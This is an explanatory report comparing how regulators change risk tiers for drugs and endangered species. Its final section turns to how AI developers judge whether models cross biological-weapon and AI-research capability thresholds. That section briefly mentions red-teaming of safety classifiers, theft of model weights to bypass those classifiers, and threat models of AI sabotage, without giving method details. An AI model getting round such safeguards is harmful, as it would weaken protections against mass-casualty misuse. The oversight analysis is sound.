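The records were poor. From 2010 to 2018, officials linked only two deaths or serious injuries to gear from the United States, but they could not trace most entanglements to any country. Researchers estimate that people find fewer than half of the carcasses. The Fisheries Service filled these gaps with assumptions and estimated about 46 deaths a decade from the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries. When it had a range of plausible values, it generally chose one that implied more risk to the whales. It acknowledged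 that its population model "very likely" overestimated the chance of a decline, but it thought Congress required this approach. A 1979 congressional report had referred to giving "the benefit of the doubt to the species".

The court held that the Fisheries Service may not do this. It read "likely" in the Act as "more likely than not". On that reading, a fishery would pass if the best estimate of its chance of jeopardising a species were 40 per cent. The judges added that the Act calls for the best available data, which need not be the most pessimistic. They also said that when Congress wants officials to err on the side of caution, it says so, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires "an adequate margin of safety". If the evidence is too poor for the Fisheries Service to make a reasoned prediction, it must disregard the possible effect.

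The D.C. Circuit (2023) cancelled the biological opinion as it applied to the two fisheries and sent a related rule on fishing gear back to the Fisheries Service. Congress had already shielded the fisheries from stricter rules until the end of 2028.

The objection to pessimistic assumptions is a good one, because when every choice in a calculation leans the same way, the result is nobody's best estimate and readers cannot tell how much caution it includes. But ignoring whatever officials cannot predict is also biased, because it counts an unknown number of deaths as zero. The figure of two deaths or serious injuries in nine years is almost certainly too low, because most carcasses are never found.

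*Turning Tides*, a commentary in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, criticises the decision for going against what legislators said in 1979. The same sentence of the congressional report also put the burden on the agency proposing an activity to show that it would comply with the Act. The court answered that legislators vote on bills, not on the reports that accompany them. The legal reasoning is hard to fault, but restoring a policy that many officials had followed for years now requires an act of Congress.

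Greenberg Traurig's *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, a law firm's commentary, takes the ruling to mean that agencies generally cannot presume harm from uncertain effects unless a statute directs them to. The judges did not rule on listing, but their reasoning could extend to listing decisions, which also rest on the best available data, because a threatened species is one that is "likely" to become endangered. The reasoning would apply less strongly to endangered species, because the Act defines them as "in danger of extinction" and does not use the word "likely".

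### Should a downgrade need stronger evidence?

The main argument for a heavier burden on downgrades is that some mistakes are permanent. An agency that protects a secure species for too long can correct this later, but nobody can bring back a species that died out after losing protection. The Supreme Court took this view of the ESA in 1978, citing the Act's "institutionalized caution" when it stopped work on a dam that had already cost $100 million to save a fish called the snail darter. Congress softened the wording of the duty the following year by adding the word "likely", which was central to the lobster case.

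Supporters can also argue that a heavier burden encourages those who bear it to produce evidence. Fishermen know more about their own gear than the government does. They have a strong reason to make it traceable if untraceable entanglements count against their fishery, but little reason if those entanglements aren't counted. But regulators can also ask for the information directly. The gear rule in the lobster case, for example, required lobstermen to mark their ropes.

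The marijuana case shows the limits of this argument. The DEA's standard gave supporters of rescheduling a strong reason to run large trials, but by 2011 there were no such trials. A heavy burden of proof produces evidence only if someone has the money to collect it, expects to gain from it and can get permission.

The reply to the precautionary case is that needless restriction also does harm. In the lobster case, the D.C. Circuit wrote that "worst-case scenarios lie on all sides". The Fisheries Service expected its gear rule to cost lobstermen between $50 million and $90 million over six years. Closing fisheries would destroy jobs, and losing income may harm people's health. A presumption in favour of one protected species can also harm another, as when officials manage water levels to protect a sparrow at a hawk's expense.

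Patients bear some of the harm from legal restrictions on drugs. Michael Krawitz, a disabled Air Force veteran, was one of the petitioners in the 2013 marijuana case. The Department of Veterans Affairs would not complete his forms for Oregon's medical marijuana programme, and the only reason it gave was that the drug was in Schedule I. He paid a private doctor about $140 a year instead. That is a small sum, but patients who go without a useful treatment lose much more, and they are harder for a court or an agency to see.

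Wrongly downgrading a risk and wrongly refusing to downgrade it can both do harm, so the burden of proof should depend on how likely each mistake is and how much damage it would do. By that standard, downgrading a species calls for more caution than downgrading a drug. Extinction is final, while the DEA can return a drug to a stricter schedule, even if it cannot undo the dependence that people have developed in the meantime. American law has come closer to the reverse. The DEA demanded trials with hundreds or thousands of patients before it would reschedule marijuana, while the Fish and Wildlife Service removed a squirrel from the endangered list based on trapping records.

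Legislators who want more caution can write it into the decision rule and leave the scientific estimates alone. The CITES criteria and the Red List's five-year wait both work this way. Scientists can then report their best estimates, and anyone who finds the rule too cautious can argue against it openly.

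## How long do changes take, and what happens while they are pending?

An item normally keeps its tier until officials decide, so a delay has the same effect as a refusal while it lasts. Waits of ten years or more are common in both American drug scheduling and species listing. The main exceptions are emergency powers, which let officials impose stricter controls before completing a full evaluation.

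### Waiting for an American listing

The Endangered Species Act allows about two years from a petition to a final listing. Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016), in *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing*, measured how long 1,338 listed species had spent in review between 1973 and 2014. The median was 12.1 years. Plants and invertebrates waited longer than vertebrates. Mongabay's examples from the data are the island night lizard, which took 1.19 years, and the prairie fringed orchid, which took 14.7. The slowest listing took about 38 years.

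Some of these waits began before Congress set the two-year timetable in 1982, so not all of the excess was unlawful. But the study leaves out species that were still waiting in 2014, and Puckett told Mongabay there may be more imperilled species among them.

Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson (2022), in *Too few, too late*, counted from the date of the petition instead and found shorter waits.

| Petition received | Number in the sample | Median wait for listing |
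|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 49 | 5.9 years |
| 2000–2009 | 203 | 9.1 years |
| 2010–2020 | 26 | 3.0 years |

Their suggestion that the Fish and Wildlife Service was quicker in the last period because it had fewer petitions is doubtful. The Center for Biological Diversity's 2010 petition alone named 404 species, so the 26 are presumably only those that the Service had listed by 2020. A species from that petition that is still waiting doesn't appear in the table, and a species petitioned in 2015 could appear only if it waited five years or less. The median for the last period will probably rise as the Service finishes the slower cases.

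To see how rare species are by the time they get protection, Eberhard and colleagues also collected population figures for 602 species listed from 1992 to 2020 and compared them with an earlier study of listings from 1985 to 1991. In the earlier period, the median population at listing was 1,075 for vertebrates, 999 for invertebrates and fewer than 120 for plants. The later figures did not differ significantly, even though the researchers used the highest number whenever the Service gave a range. Six species had no known survivors in the wild when the Service listed them.

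Eberhard and colleagues suspect that most of these species had become rare long before anyone petitioned for them. If so, the Service has mainly been working through an old backlog rather than failing to notice recent collapses. A year's delay does less damage to a plant that has held steady at 100 individuals for decades than to an animal losing a fifth of its population every year. But a very small population can die out through bad luck alone, such as one fire or one failed breeding season, and each year of delay adds to that risk.

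The backlog includes the 159 species from the 2010 petition that Greenwald and colleagues counted as undecided. In November 2022 nearly 400 species were waiting for decisions, most for more than ten years, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Fish and Wildlife Service Drops Ball on Protecting 42 Species* (2022). The Service drew up a workplan in 2016 to clear the backlog, but had missed its targets in every fiscal year since. After two decades of legal action on its behalf, the Sacramento Mountains checkerspot butterfly was down to eight individuals at the last count.

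The Center also says that at least 48 species have gone extinct while waiting for protection. Some were probably beyond recovery when the wait began, so nobody can tell how many a prompt listing would have saved.

### From a Red List warning to CITES protection

CITES has no deadline for bringing a threatened species to a vote. Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019) describes a study by Eyal Frank and David Wilcove of 958 species that the Red List identifies as endangered by international trade. CITES did not cover 28 per cent of them. About 62 per cent had either waited as long as 19 years for protection or were still waiting, some after 24 years. The most threatened species fared no better than the rest.

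But 36 per cent of the species had CITES protection before they appeared on the Red List. Governments may have had information that the Red List's assessors lacked, or the assessors may have been short of staff. A Red List entry is an imperfect starting point for measuring delay, since it can come late too.

In a larger study, *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023) identified 2,211 such species, of which 904, or 41 per cent, were not in any CITES appendix. Of those 904, 370 were Endangered or Critically Endangered. The two studies chose their species differently, so the rise from 28 to 41 per cent does not mean that CITES has fallen further behind. Not every species identified would benefit from trade controls, since foreign demand may be only a small part of the problem for some of them.

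Challender and colleagues blame the gap on how proposals come about. Some governments lack the money or the scientists to prepare one. Campaign groups often help draft proposals, or write their own and look for a government to submit them. Famous animals attract support more easily than obscure fish or trees. No one is responsible for checking the Red List to make sure that each species threatened by trade is considered, although in November 2022 the conference asked its scientific committees to consider ways of alerting governments to overlooked species.

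### Hydrocodone

In 1970 Congress put hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller, in Schedule II, but put products combining limited doses of it with another medicine, such as acetaminophen (paracetamol), in Schedule III. Vicodin is one of these products. A doctor petitioned in 1999 to move the combination products to Schedule II, according to the DEA (2014), and the change took effect on 6 October 2014.

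| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Petition, until the DEA asks the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for an evaluation | 1999–2004 | About 5 years |
| First HHS evaluation, which recommends Schedule III | 2004–2008 | About 4 years |
| DEA's request for a new evaluation, until HHS recommends Schedule II | 2009–December 2013 | 4 to 5 years |
| HHS's recommendation, until the upgrade takes effect | December 2013–October 2014 | Under 10 months |

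The formal rulemaking was the quickest part, and nearly all of the 15 years went on the steps before it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) published its proposal in February 2014 and received 573 comments, 52 per cent of them in favour, and no requests for a hearing. HHS's 2008 recommendation had been a serious obstacle because HHS's scientific findings bind the DEA in the early stages, so the DEA sent more data and asked HHS to look again.

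In 2012, Congress required the FDA to hold a public meeting on the question, and in January 2013 the FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II. HHS gave the vote "careful consideration" and changed its recommendation that December. By then it also had several more years of data on abuse, so the vote may not have been decisive. But the law did force HHS to discuss the matter in public by a set date, which the Controlled Substances Act (CSA) does not require.

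Three government researchers, Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton, compared prescribing in the three years before the upgrade with the year after it. The Hospitalist reports that prescriptions for hydrocodone combination products fell by 22 per cent (26.3 million) and that pharmacies dispensed 16 per cent fewer tablets (1.1 billion). The loss of refills accounted for 74 per cent of the fall in prescriptions. *Prescriptions for hydrocodone containing combination drugs drop* reports that prescriptions for other opioids rose by 4.9 per cent.

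The upgrade therefore worked mostly through Schedule II's ban on refills, rather than by persuading doctors that the drug was more dangerous. Some doctors probably wrote one larger prescription instead of allowing refills, which would explain why the number of tablets fell less than the number of prescriptions.

The effect on patients is less clear. An FDA interview with Lurie shows that all three researchers worked for the FDA or its parent department, so they were assessing a change that their own agencies had recommended. Walley (2016), in *More restrictive DEA scheduling of hydrocodone combination products*, points out that they did not report whether the fall lasted beyond 12 months or affected pain treatment, addiction or overdoses. Without that information, no one can work out how much harm the 15-year wait did.

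Later studies of cancer patients differ on how the upgrade affected prescribing. *Effects of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pain Management Practices* reports that among older women and men with early breast cancer, the share using hydrocodone fell from about 55 to nearly 40 per cent, while the share using other opioids rose from about 43 to 50 per cent. The largest increase was in tramadol, which is in Schedule IV, so an upgrade can push some users towards a drug in a looser tier. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* also reports an immediate drop in hydrocodone prescribing, but prescribing was already declining, and the move to other opioids was temporary. In patients dying of lung cancer, *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management* reports no significant immediate change, only a steady decline over the whole period.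 A simple before-and-after comparison like that of Jones and colleagues therefore probably overstates the upgrade's effect by including some decline that would have happened anyway.

### Temporary scheduling

The DEA's emergency power lets it move much faster against a new drug. It can put the substance in Schedule I for two years and extend the order for one more while it completes the ordinary process. It does not need a finished HHS evaluation and has to consider only three of the CSA's eight factors: the pattern of abuse, the scale of abuse and the risk to public health. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) adds that temporary orders, unlike other scheduling orders, are not subject to judicial review.

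An order of this kind is a provisional upgrade, a move to a stricter tier before officials have proved the full case. It keeps the drug under control during a long evaluation, when the drug would otherwise be on open sale.

The DEA used this power on five "designer" benzodiazepines, sedatives related to Valium and Xanax that had no approved medical use in the United States. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs had voted in 2020 and 2021 to control them, which obliged the United States to do the same. The DEA asked HHS for an evaluation in March 2022. In July 2023, before HHS had replied, it temporarily put all five in Schedule I. HHS replied in June 2025, 39 months after the request and five weeks before the temporary order was due to expire. The DEA extended the order on 25 July, one day before it expired, and proposed making the controls permanent. The permanent rule took effect on 1 April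 2026.

HHS agreed that the drugs belonged in Schedule I, so the provisional upgrade did little harm here and kept them under control for more than two and a half years while the agencies finished their work. But one of the five, etizolam, is an approved medicine for anxiety and insomnia in other countries. If HHS had found good evidence for that use, people would have faced Schedule I penalties for almost two years over a drug that belonged in a looser schedule, with no way to challenge the order in court. That risk is a good reason for the time limit. The limit also gives officials a deadline, though the agencies used nearly all of the available time here.

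Xylazine, a veterinary sedative that the FDA found hard to compare with any drug already in the schedules, was still uncontrolled under federal law in June 2025, although members of Congress had introduced bills to schedule it.

The equivalent for species is emergency listing. Under the ESA, the Fish and Wildlife Service can list a species immediately if an emergency poses a significant risk to its well-being. The listing lapses after 240 days, compared with the DEA's three years, unless the Service has completed the ordinary rulemaking by then. The short limit protects landowners from long restrictions based on weak evidence, but it also gives the Service eight months to do what usually takes years, so an understaffed agency could reasonably hesitate to start.

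### Fentanyl-related substances

In February 2018 the DEA used a temporary order to control a whole family of variants of fentanyl, a powerful opioid that chemists can modify by altering parts of the molecule. The order covered any substance whose structure differed from fentanyl's in specified ways, including substances that nobody had yet made or sold.

The DEA did not begin ordinary scheduling for the family. The Congressional Research Service thinks this was probably because the family includes thousands of chemicals, many of which have unknown effects, potential for abuse and medical value. The CSA requires findings on those points, so the temporary order could not lead to a permanent rule in the usual way. When the order was about to expire in February 2020, Congress extended it by statute, and it did so several more times. The CSA would have limited the order to three years, but Congress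 kept it in force for seven, until the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 made the family's place in Schedule I permanent.

Supporters of controlling drugs by chemical family can argue that if officials have to evaluate each variant separately, a manufacturer can always stay ahead of the law by switching to a new one as soon as they finish. Each evaluation takes months or years, while a competent chemist may need far less time to change a molecule. Each new variant may also kill people before officials have enough evidence to act on it.

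The argument against this is that the whole family carries the strictest schedule's penalties because of what some members do. Molecules with similar structures can act quite differently in the body, and a few of the thousands in the family might be harmless, or useful as painkillers or overdose treatments. Placing them in Schedule I makes it harder to find out which, for the same reasons that marijuana trials were difficult.

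CITES also lists whole groups, including, as Challender and colleagues note, all of the roughly 28,000 species of orchid. But nearly all of them are in Appendix II, where trade remains lawful with a permit. Listing an orchid by mistake means some paperwork for its growers, whereas the same mistake with a fentanyl variant can send someone to prison. The argument for classifying by family is therefore stronger when the tier is mild or when individual members can be removed quickly. The 2018 order put fentanyl variants in a strict tier with no quick way to remove one. Even so, given how many people fentanyl kills, the DEA had a good case for covering the family first and reviewing its members afterwards. It is less clear that the review will happen, because once the status is permanent there is no expiry date to force it.

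### What people do during the wait

Traders and landowners can see most changes of tier coming. Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, that a last-minute ban can itself increase trade. According to AP (2007), a CITES ban takes between 240 and 420 days to come into force, and trade in the species tends to rise in the meantime as dealers try to beat the deadline. The 240 days are made up of the treaty's 150 days' notice for a proposal and the 90 days before an amendment takes effect.

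Prices can also climb after a ban. Rivalan and colleagues cited rhino horn, whose price in South Korea rose by 400 per cent in two years, and poaching of black rhinos also increased. Susan Mainka of the IUCN disagreed that delay always has this effect. She told AP that many proposals on elephants since 1989 had not produced similar jumps in illegal trade.

A later study suggests that both sides were partly right, because mammals and reptiles responded differently to trade bans. Clark (2022), in *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*, describes work by the economists Hugo Mialon, Tilman Klumpp and Michael Williams on all 41 mammals and 20 reptiles that received CITES bans between 1979 and 2018. They compared changes in the Red List status of these species with changes in thousands of species without a ban. A ban was associated with a reduction of up to 17 per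 cent in the probability that a mammal species was endangered or worse, and an increase of up to 42.6 per cent for reptiles.

The economists' explanation is that legal trade in the reptiles rose sharply just before the bans, while trade in the mammals did not. Tortoises and lizards are mostly easier to catch and cheaper to ship than gazelles or bears, so a dealer can collect a large number in a few months. Among the reptiles, only two crocodile species improved in status after their bans, while several tortoise species deteriorated.

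The result for reptiles rests on only 20 species. Governments may also ban trade in a reptile because they expect its numbers to fall, in which case it would have declined even without a rush to buy. The researchers also had no historical data on other conservation measures. The spikes in trade are still direct evidence that dealers respond to an announcement, however much of the later decline those spikes caused.

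Mialon concludes that governments should ban trade earlier, when a species is only near threatened, because the last few specimens fetch high prices and a final rush to trade before the ban does more damage to a small population. He thinks this rush is generally impossible to prevent, since CITES works in public, but governments could limit it. Rivalan and colleagues recommended closer control of permits and quotas during the transition, and an exporting country can refuse permits for a species as soon as someone proposes a ban.

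American landowners have a similar incentive. An owner who expects a listing can lawfully clear the habitat first so that the species can't live there, and a 12-year queue leaves plenty of time to do it. The incentive has probably weakened since July 2026, when the agencies stopped treating habitat change by itself as take, because owners now have less to lose from a listing.

### Why changes take so long

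Limited funding explains part of the delay in listing species. Puckett and colleagues found that the Service listed more species in years when it had a larger listing budget. Eberhard and colleagues report that this budget, adjusted for inflation, fell from a peak of $25.9 million in 2010 to $20.1 million in 2020. The Center for Biological Diversity says the Service has contributed to the shortage by asking Congress since 1998 to cap its spending on listing, which prevents it from moving money from other programmes to reduce the backlog. The Center also says that a listing decision involves more than 20 officials, many of whom know little about the species. More money would not necessarily speed up such a review.

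Gaps in the science account for less of the waiting than one might expect. They explain why the DEA could not schedule the fentanyl family in the ordinary way, and HHS changed its mind on hydrocodone, which shows that the evidence was open to dispute. But the DEA went five years after the hydrocodone petition without asking HHS for an evaluation, and many species wait in a queue while nobody studies them. A lack of data may be one reason plants and invertebrates wait longer than vertebrates, though fewer people also lobby for them.

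Judging by figures from Puckett and colleagues, the delay usually comes before the lawsuit, though lawsuits are often blamed for it and do take up officials' time. When someone sued to get a proposed rule, the species had already waited 4.19 years longer than species without lawsuits. For suits over a final rule, the difference was 0.70 years. By the Center's count, it had taken legal action over all but one of the 45 species that the Service listed or proposed for listing in the 2022 fiscal year. If the Service's capacity is fixed, though, a court order for one species may delay another.

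Political choice is the hardest cause to measure, because officials seldom admit to it. Noah Greenwald of the Center told Madden, in *Budget squeezes hindering US efforts to save endangered species*, that the Service avoids listing some species because it fears Congress would respond by weakening the ESA. Greenwald's organisation regularly sues the Service, so his account of its motives needs independent support. Puckett and colleagues offer a little. They found that the rate of listing varied between policy periods, which roughly matched presidential administrations, even after they allowed for the budget. Eberhard and colleagues found no clear link between funding and the party in power. Administrations may therefore differ more in how willing they are to list species than in how much money the Service gets.

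Congress can remove most of the delay because it does not have to follow the CSA's criteria or procedures. In 2000 it ordered the Attorney General to schedule the sedative GHB by a fixed date and provided that the drug would count as scheduled even if the Attorney General missed that date. The ESA has no such provision, so a species stays unprotected when the Service misses a deadline.

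## How do AI developers decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

Government scientists may spend years evaluating a drug, but an AI developer usually classifies a model before releasing it, and the next model may follow within weeks. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released that model's successor on 9 November. The developer runs most of the tests itself. Outsiders can criticise the decision, but the frameworks give them no right to petition for a different one.

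### Three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a frontier-safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table compares those versions.

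| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Capability or usage threshold | High or Critical capability | Critical Capability Level |
| First biological threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making a known weapon | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | Enough help for people with low or moderate resources to add to the risk of severe harm |
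| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |
| What follows | Stronger safeguards and a public account of the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Review of the safety case before release |

All three set their first biological threshold at roughly the same point, where a model could help people make a weapon they could not make on their own. Google DeepMind also sets an alert level below each threshold, so that its testers get a warning before a model reaches the threshold.

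Anthropic has four thresholds:

- AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1)
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones (CB-2)
- AI that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that it could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later
- AI that automates research, or dramatically speeds it up, in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

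Until February 2026, an Anthropic model that crossed a capability threshold moved to a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic had also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy by the think tank GovAI. The current version calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, and "ASL-3" is now mainly the name for one set of protections. Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to carry out alone.

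### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. Afterwards, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

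A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much of it.

Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also has 30 days to publish one after deciding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

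External review is the closest equivalent to the health department's role in drug scheduling. Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and have 30 days to publish their comments. Their comments are not binding, unlike the health department's scientific findings.

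### The biological threat models

A threat model sets out who might misuse an AI model, what they want to do and what stops them now. In CB-1, the person has something like an undergraduate science degree and wants to make a known weapon but lacks specialist knowledge. Testers therefore try to find out whether the AI model can supply that knowledge.

CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can do that specialist's job from design to deployment.

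Tests with difficult virology questions are relevant to CB-1, but a model could answer every question well and still be a poor substitute for a leading scientist, who also has to choose a promising approach and notice when it is failing.

### The automated tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the model, gives results for three automated tests relevant to CB-1.

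| Test | Result that Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the average for human experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA suppliers | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five criteria for one pathogen |

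The model scored above the line on the first two tests and far below it on the third. Anthropic gave the third test little weight and plans to drop it, because its automatic grader can pass a design that would not work in a laboratory and fail one that would. Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that the model may cross CB-1, and applied the same protections it had applied to earlier models.

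### Expert probing and human trials

Automated tests do not measure how much further a person would get with the model than without it, so Anthropic also has people use it. Specialists worked through attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means it gave them nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and 4 means it gave them insights that only a few world-leading experts could provide.

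The biologists gave a median score of 2, meaning that the model's help saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. None of the experts Anthropic has consulted has yet given any model a 4.

An uplift trial adds a control group. Researchers give the model to some participants and only the internet to others, then compare their work. In one trial, participants wrote virology protocols with or without Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that Anthropic decided not to release generally because it was so capable. Participants with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures and those with only the internet averaged 11.6, according to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*. The average with the older Claude Opus 4.6 was 6.5, so that model already provided about 70 per cent of the improvement seen with Mythos Preview.

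The trial measures more of what matters for CB-1 than a quiz does, because it compares people with and without the model. But even with a better protocol, an amateur still has to do the laboratory work and may fail for reasons unrelated to the protocol. Trials are also expensive, and slow for a ten-week release cycle. Anthropic sometimes omits them for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that they would be unlikely to change the assessment.

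For CB-2, Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group tested whether AI could make up for missing expertise on a defensive problem. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

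That result raises the concern that the model is close to the CB-2 threshold, which is about replacing scarce experts, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. With only five teams, the graders could easily have missed a real difference, and a specialist in plant disease is not necessarily one of the few hundred people the threshold refers to. The teams also had to write plans but not carry them out.

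Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to design a dangerous agent. The model contributed a great deal to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical steps.

### The decision on new weapons

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence and errors that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. These errors are especially relevant because a team using the model would still need an expert to check its work.

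The margin seems to be narrowing. Anthropic had already called its decision on the previous model, Mythos 5, "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It had also reworded the CB-2 threshold that May.

For both models, Anthropic restricted access to a wider range of biology than CB-1 alone would require, even though it had decided that neither crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes formalizing this kind of intermediate response by adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how many of an attacker's obstacles a model removes. The idea has some merit, because a developer that is unsure about the top threshold currently has no agreed intermediate step, and the extra safeguards depend on its discretion.

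Another LessWrong post, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, finds that most of the CB-2 decision depends on human testing rather than automated tests. That is reasonable for a threshold about judgement and originality, but it means a handful of people's ratings strongly influence the decision. Three chemists who used the same model gave ratings that differed by almost the full scale.

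The November decision on Mythos 5.2 followed the same pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a new exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

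Anthropic again decided that the model did not cross CB-2. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents in detail, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance before release. His first complaint is hard to answer because Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The Endangered Species Act has no numerical thresholds either, but courts can review decisions made under it.

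### What users get after the decision

Anthropic applies different controls to the same model depending on who uses it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Marijuana is split between two schedules in much the same way.

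The safeguards rely mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. If a classifier blocks a biology request to Fable 5.1, the service can pass it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

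### From proving danger to failing to rule it out

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections for a model that it had not shown to be dangerous. It released Claude Opus 4 under them in May 2025 and called the move precautionary and provisional. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not established that Opus 4 could do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect that month, committed the company not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Applying the protections let Anthropic keep that commitment whether or not Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

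OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use software for its user. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The change follows partly from how the tests work. Most of them are easier than the real task, because developers can't, for example, ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. A model that fails an easy test will probably fail the real task too, so a low score is good evidence that the model has not reached the threshold. A high score proves much less, because the real task has steps that the test leaves out. As models improved, they began to pass the easy tests, so the results no longer showed that a model was below the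 threshold, but they didn't prove that it had crossed it.

When testers can't show whether a model is dangerous, the new approach places it under stricter controls, whereas the old approach would have kept it under looser ones. The developer still has to produce the evidence.

There is a good case for this default. A developer that adds unnecessary safeguards spends money and refuses some legitimate requests, but it can reverse the decision. Leaving out necessary safeguards could result in a mass-casualty attack. The case is weaker for users such as vaccine researchers, who need the knowledge that the classifiers block, though those who pass vetting can use the less restricted version.

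The approach also removes much of the pressure to find out what a model can actually do. In September 2026, 16 months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic was still "conservatively" treating its models as having CB-1 capabilities and said it was hard to settle the question with full confidence. It acknowledged that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. Unlike the DEA's provisional upgrade, Anthropic's had no expiry date, so it had no deadline for deciding.

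When unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers have also been more willing to assume it has if the safeguards already existed. Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 protections before it needed them for Opus 4. For CB-2, it recommends that the industry adopt roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's security levels, which is meant to withstand highly capable attackers, but it has not committed to reaching that level alone. It decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold while admitting some uncertainty, which is a lower bar than clearly ruling the danger out.

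### The AI research threshold

Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, then called AI R&D-4. But it added that confidently ruling out that level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. It therefore did much of what the higher tier required without deciding that the model belonged in that tier.

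The current policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what the staff cost. The other is for the rate of AI progress to double, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

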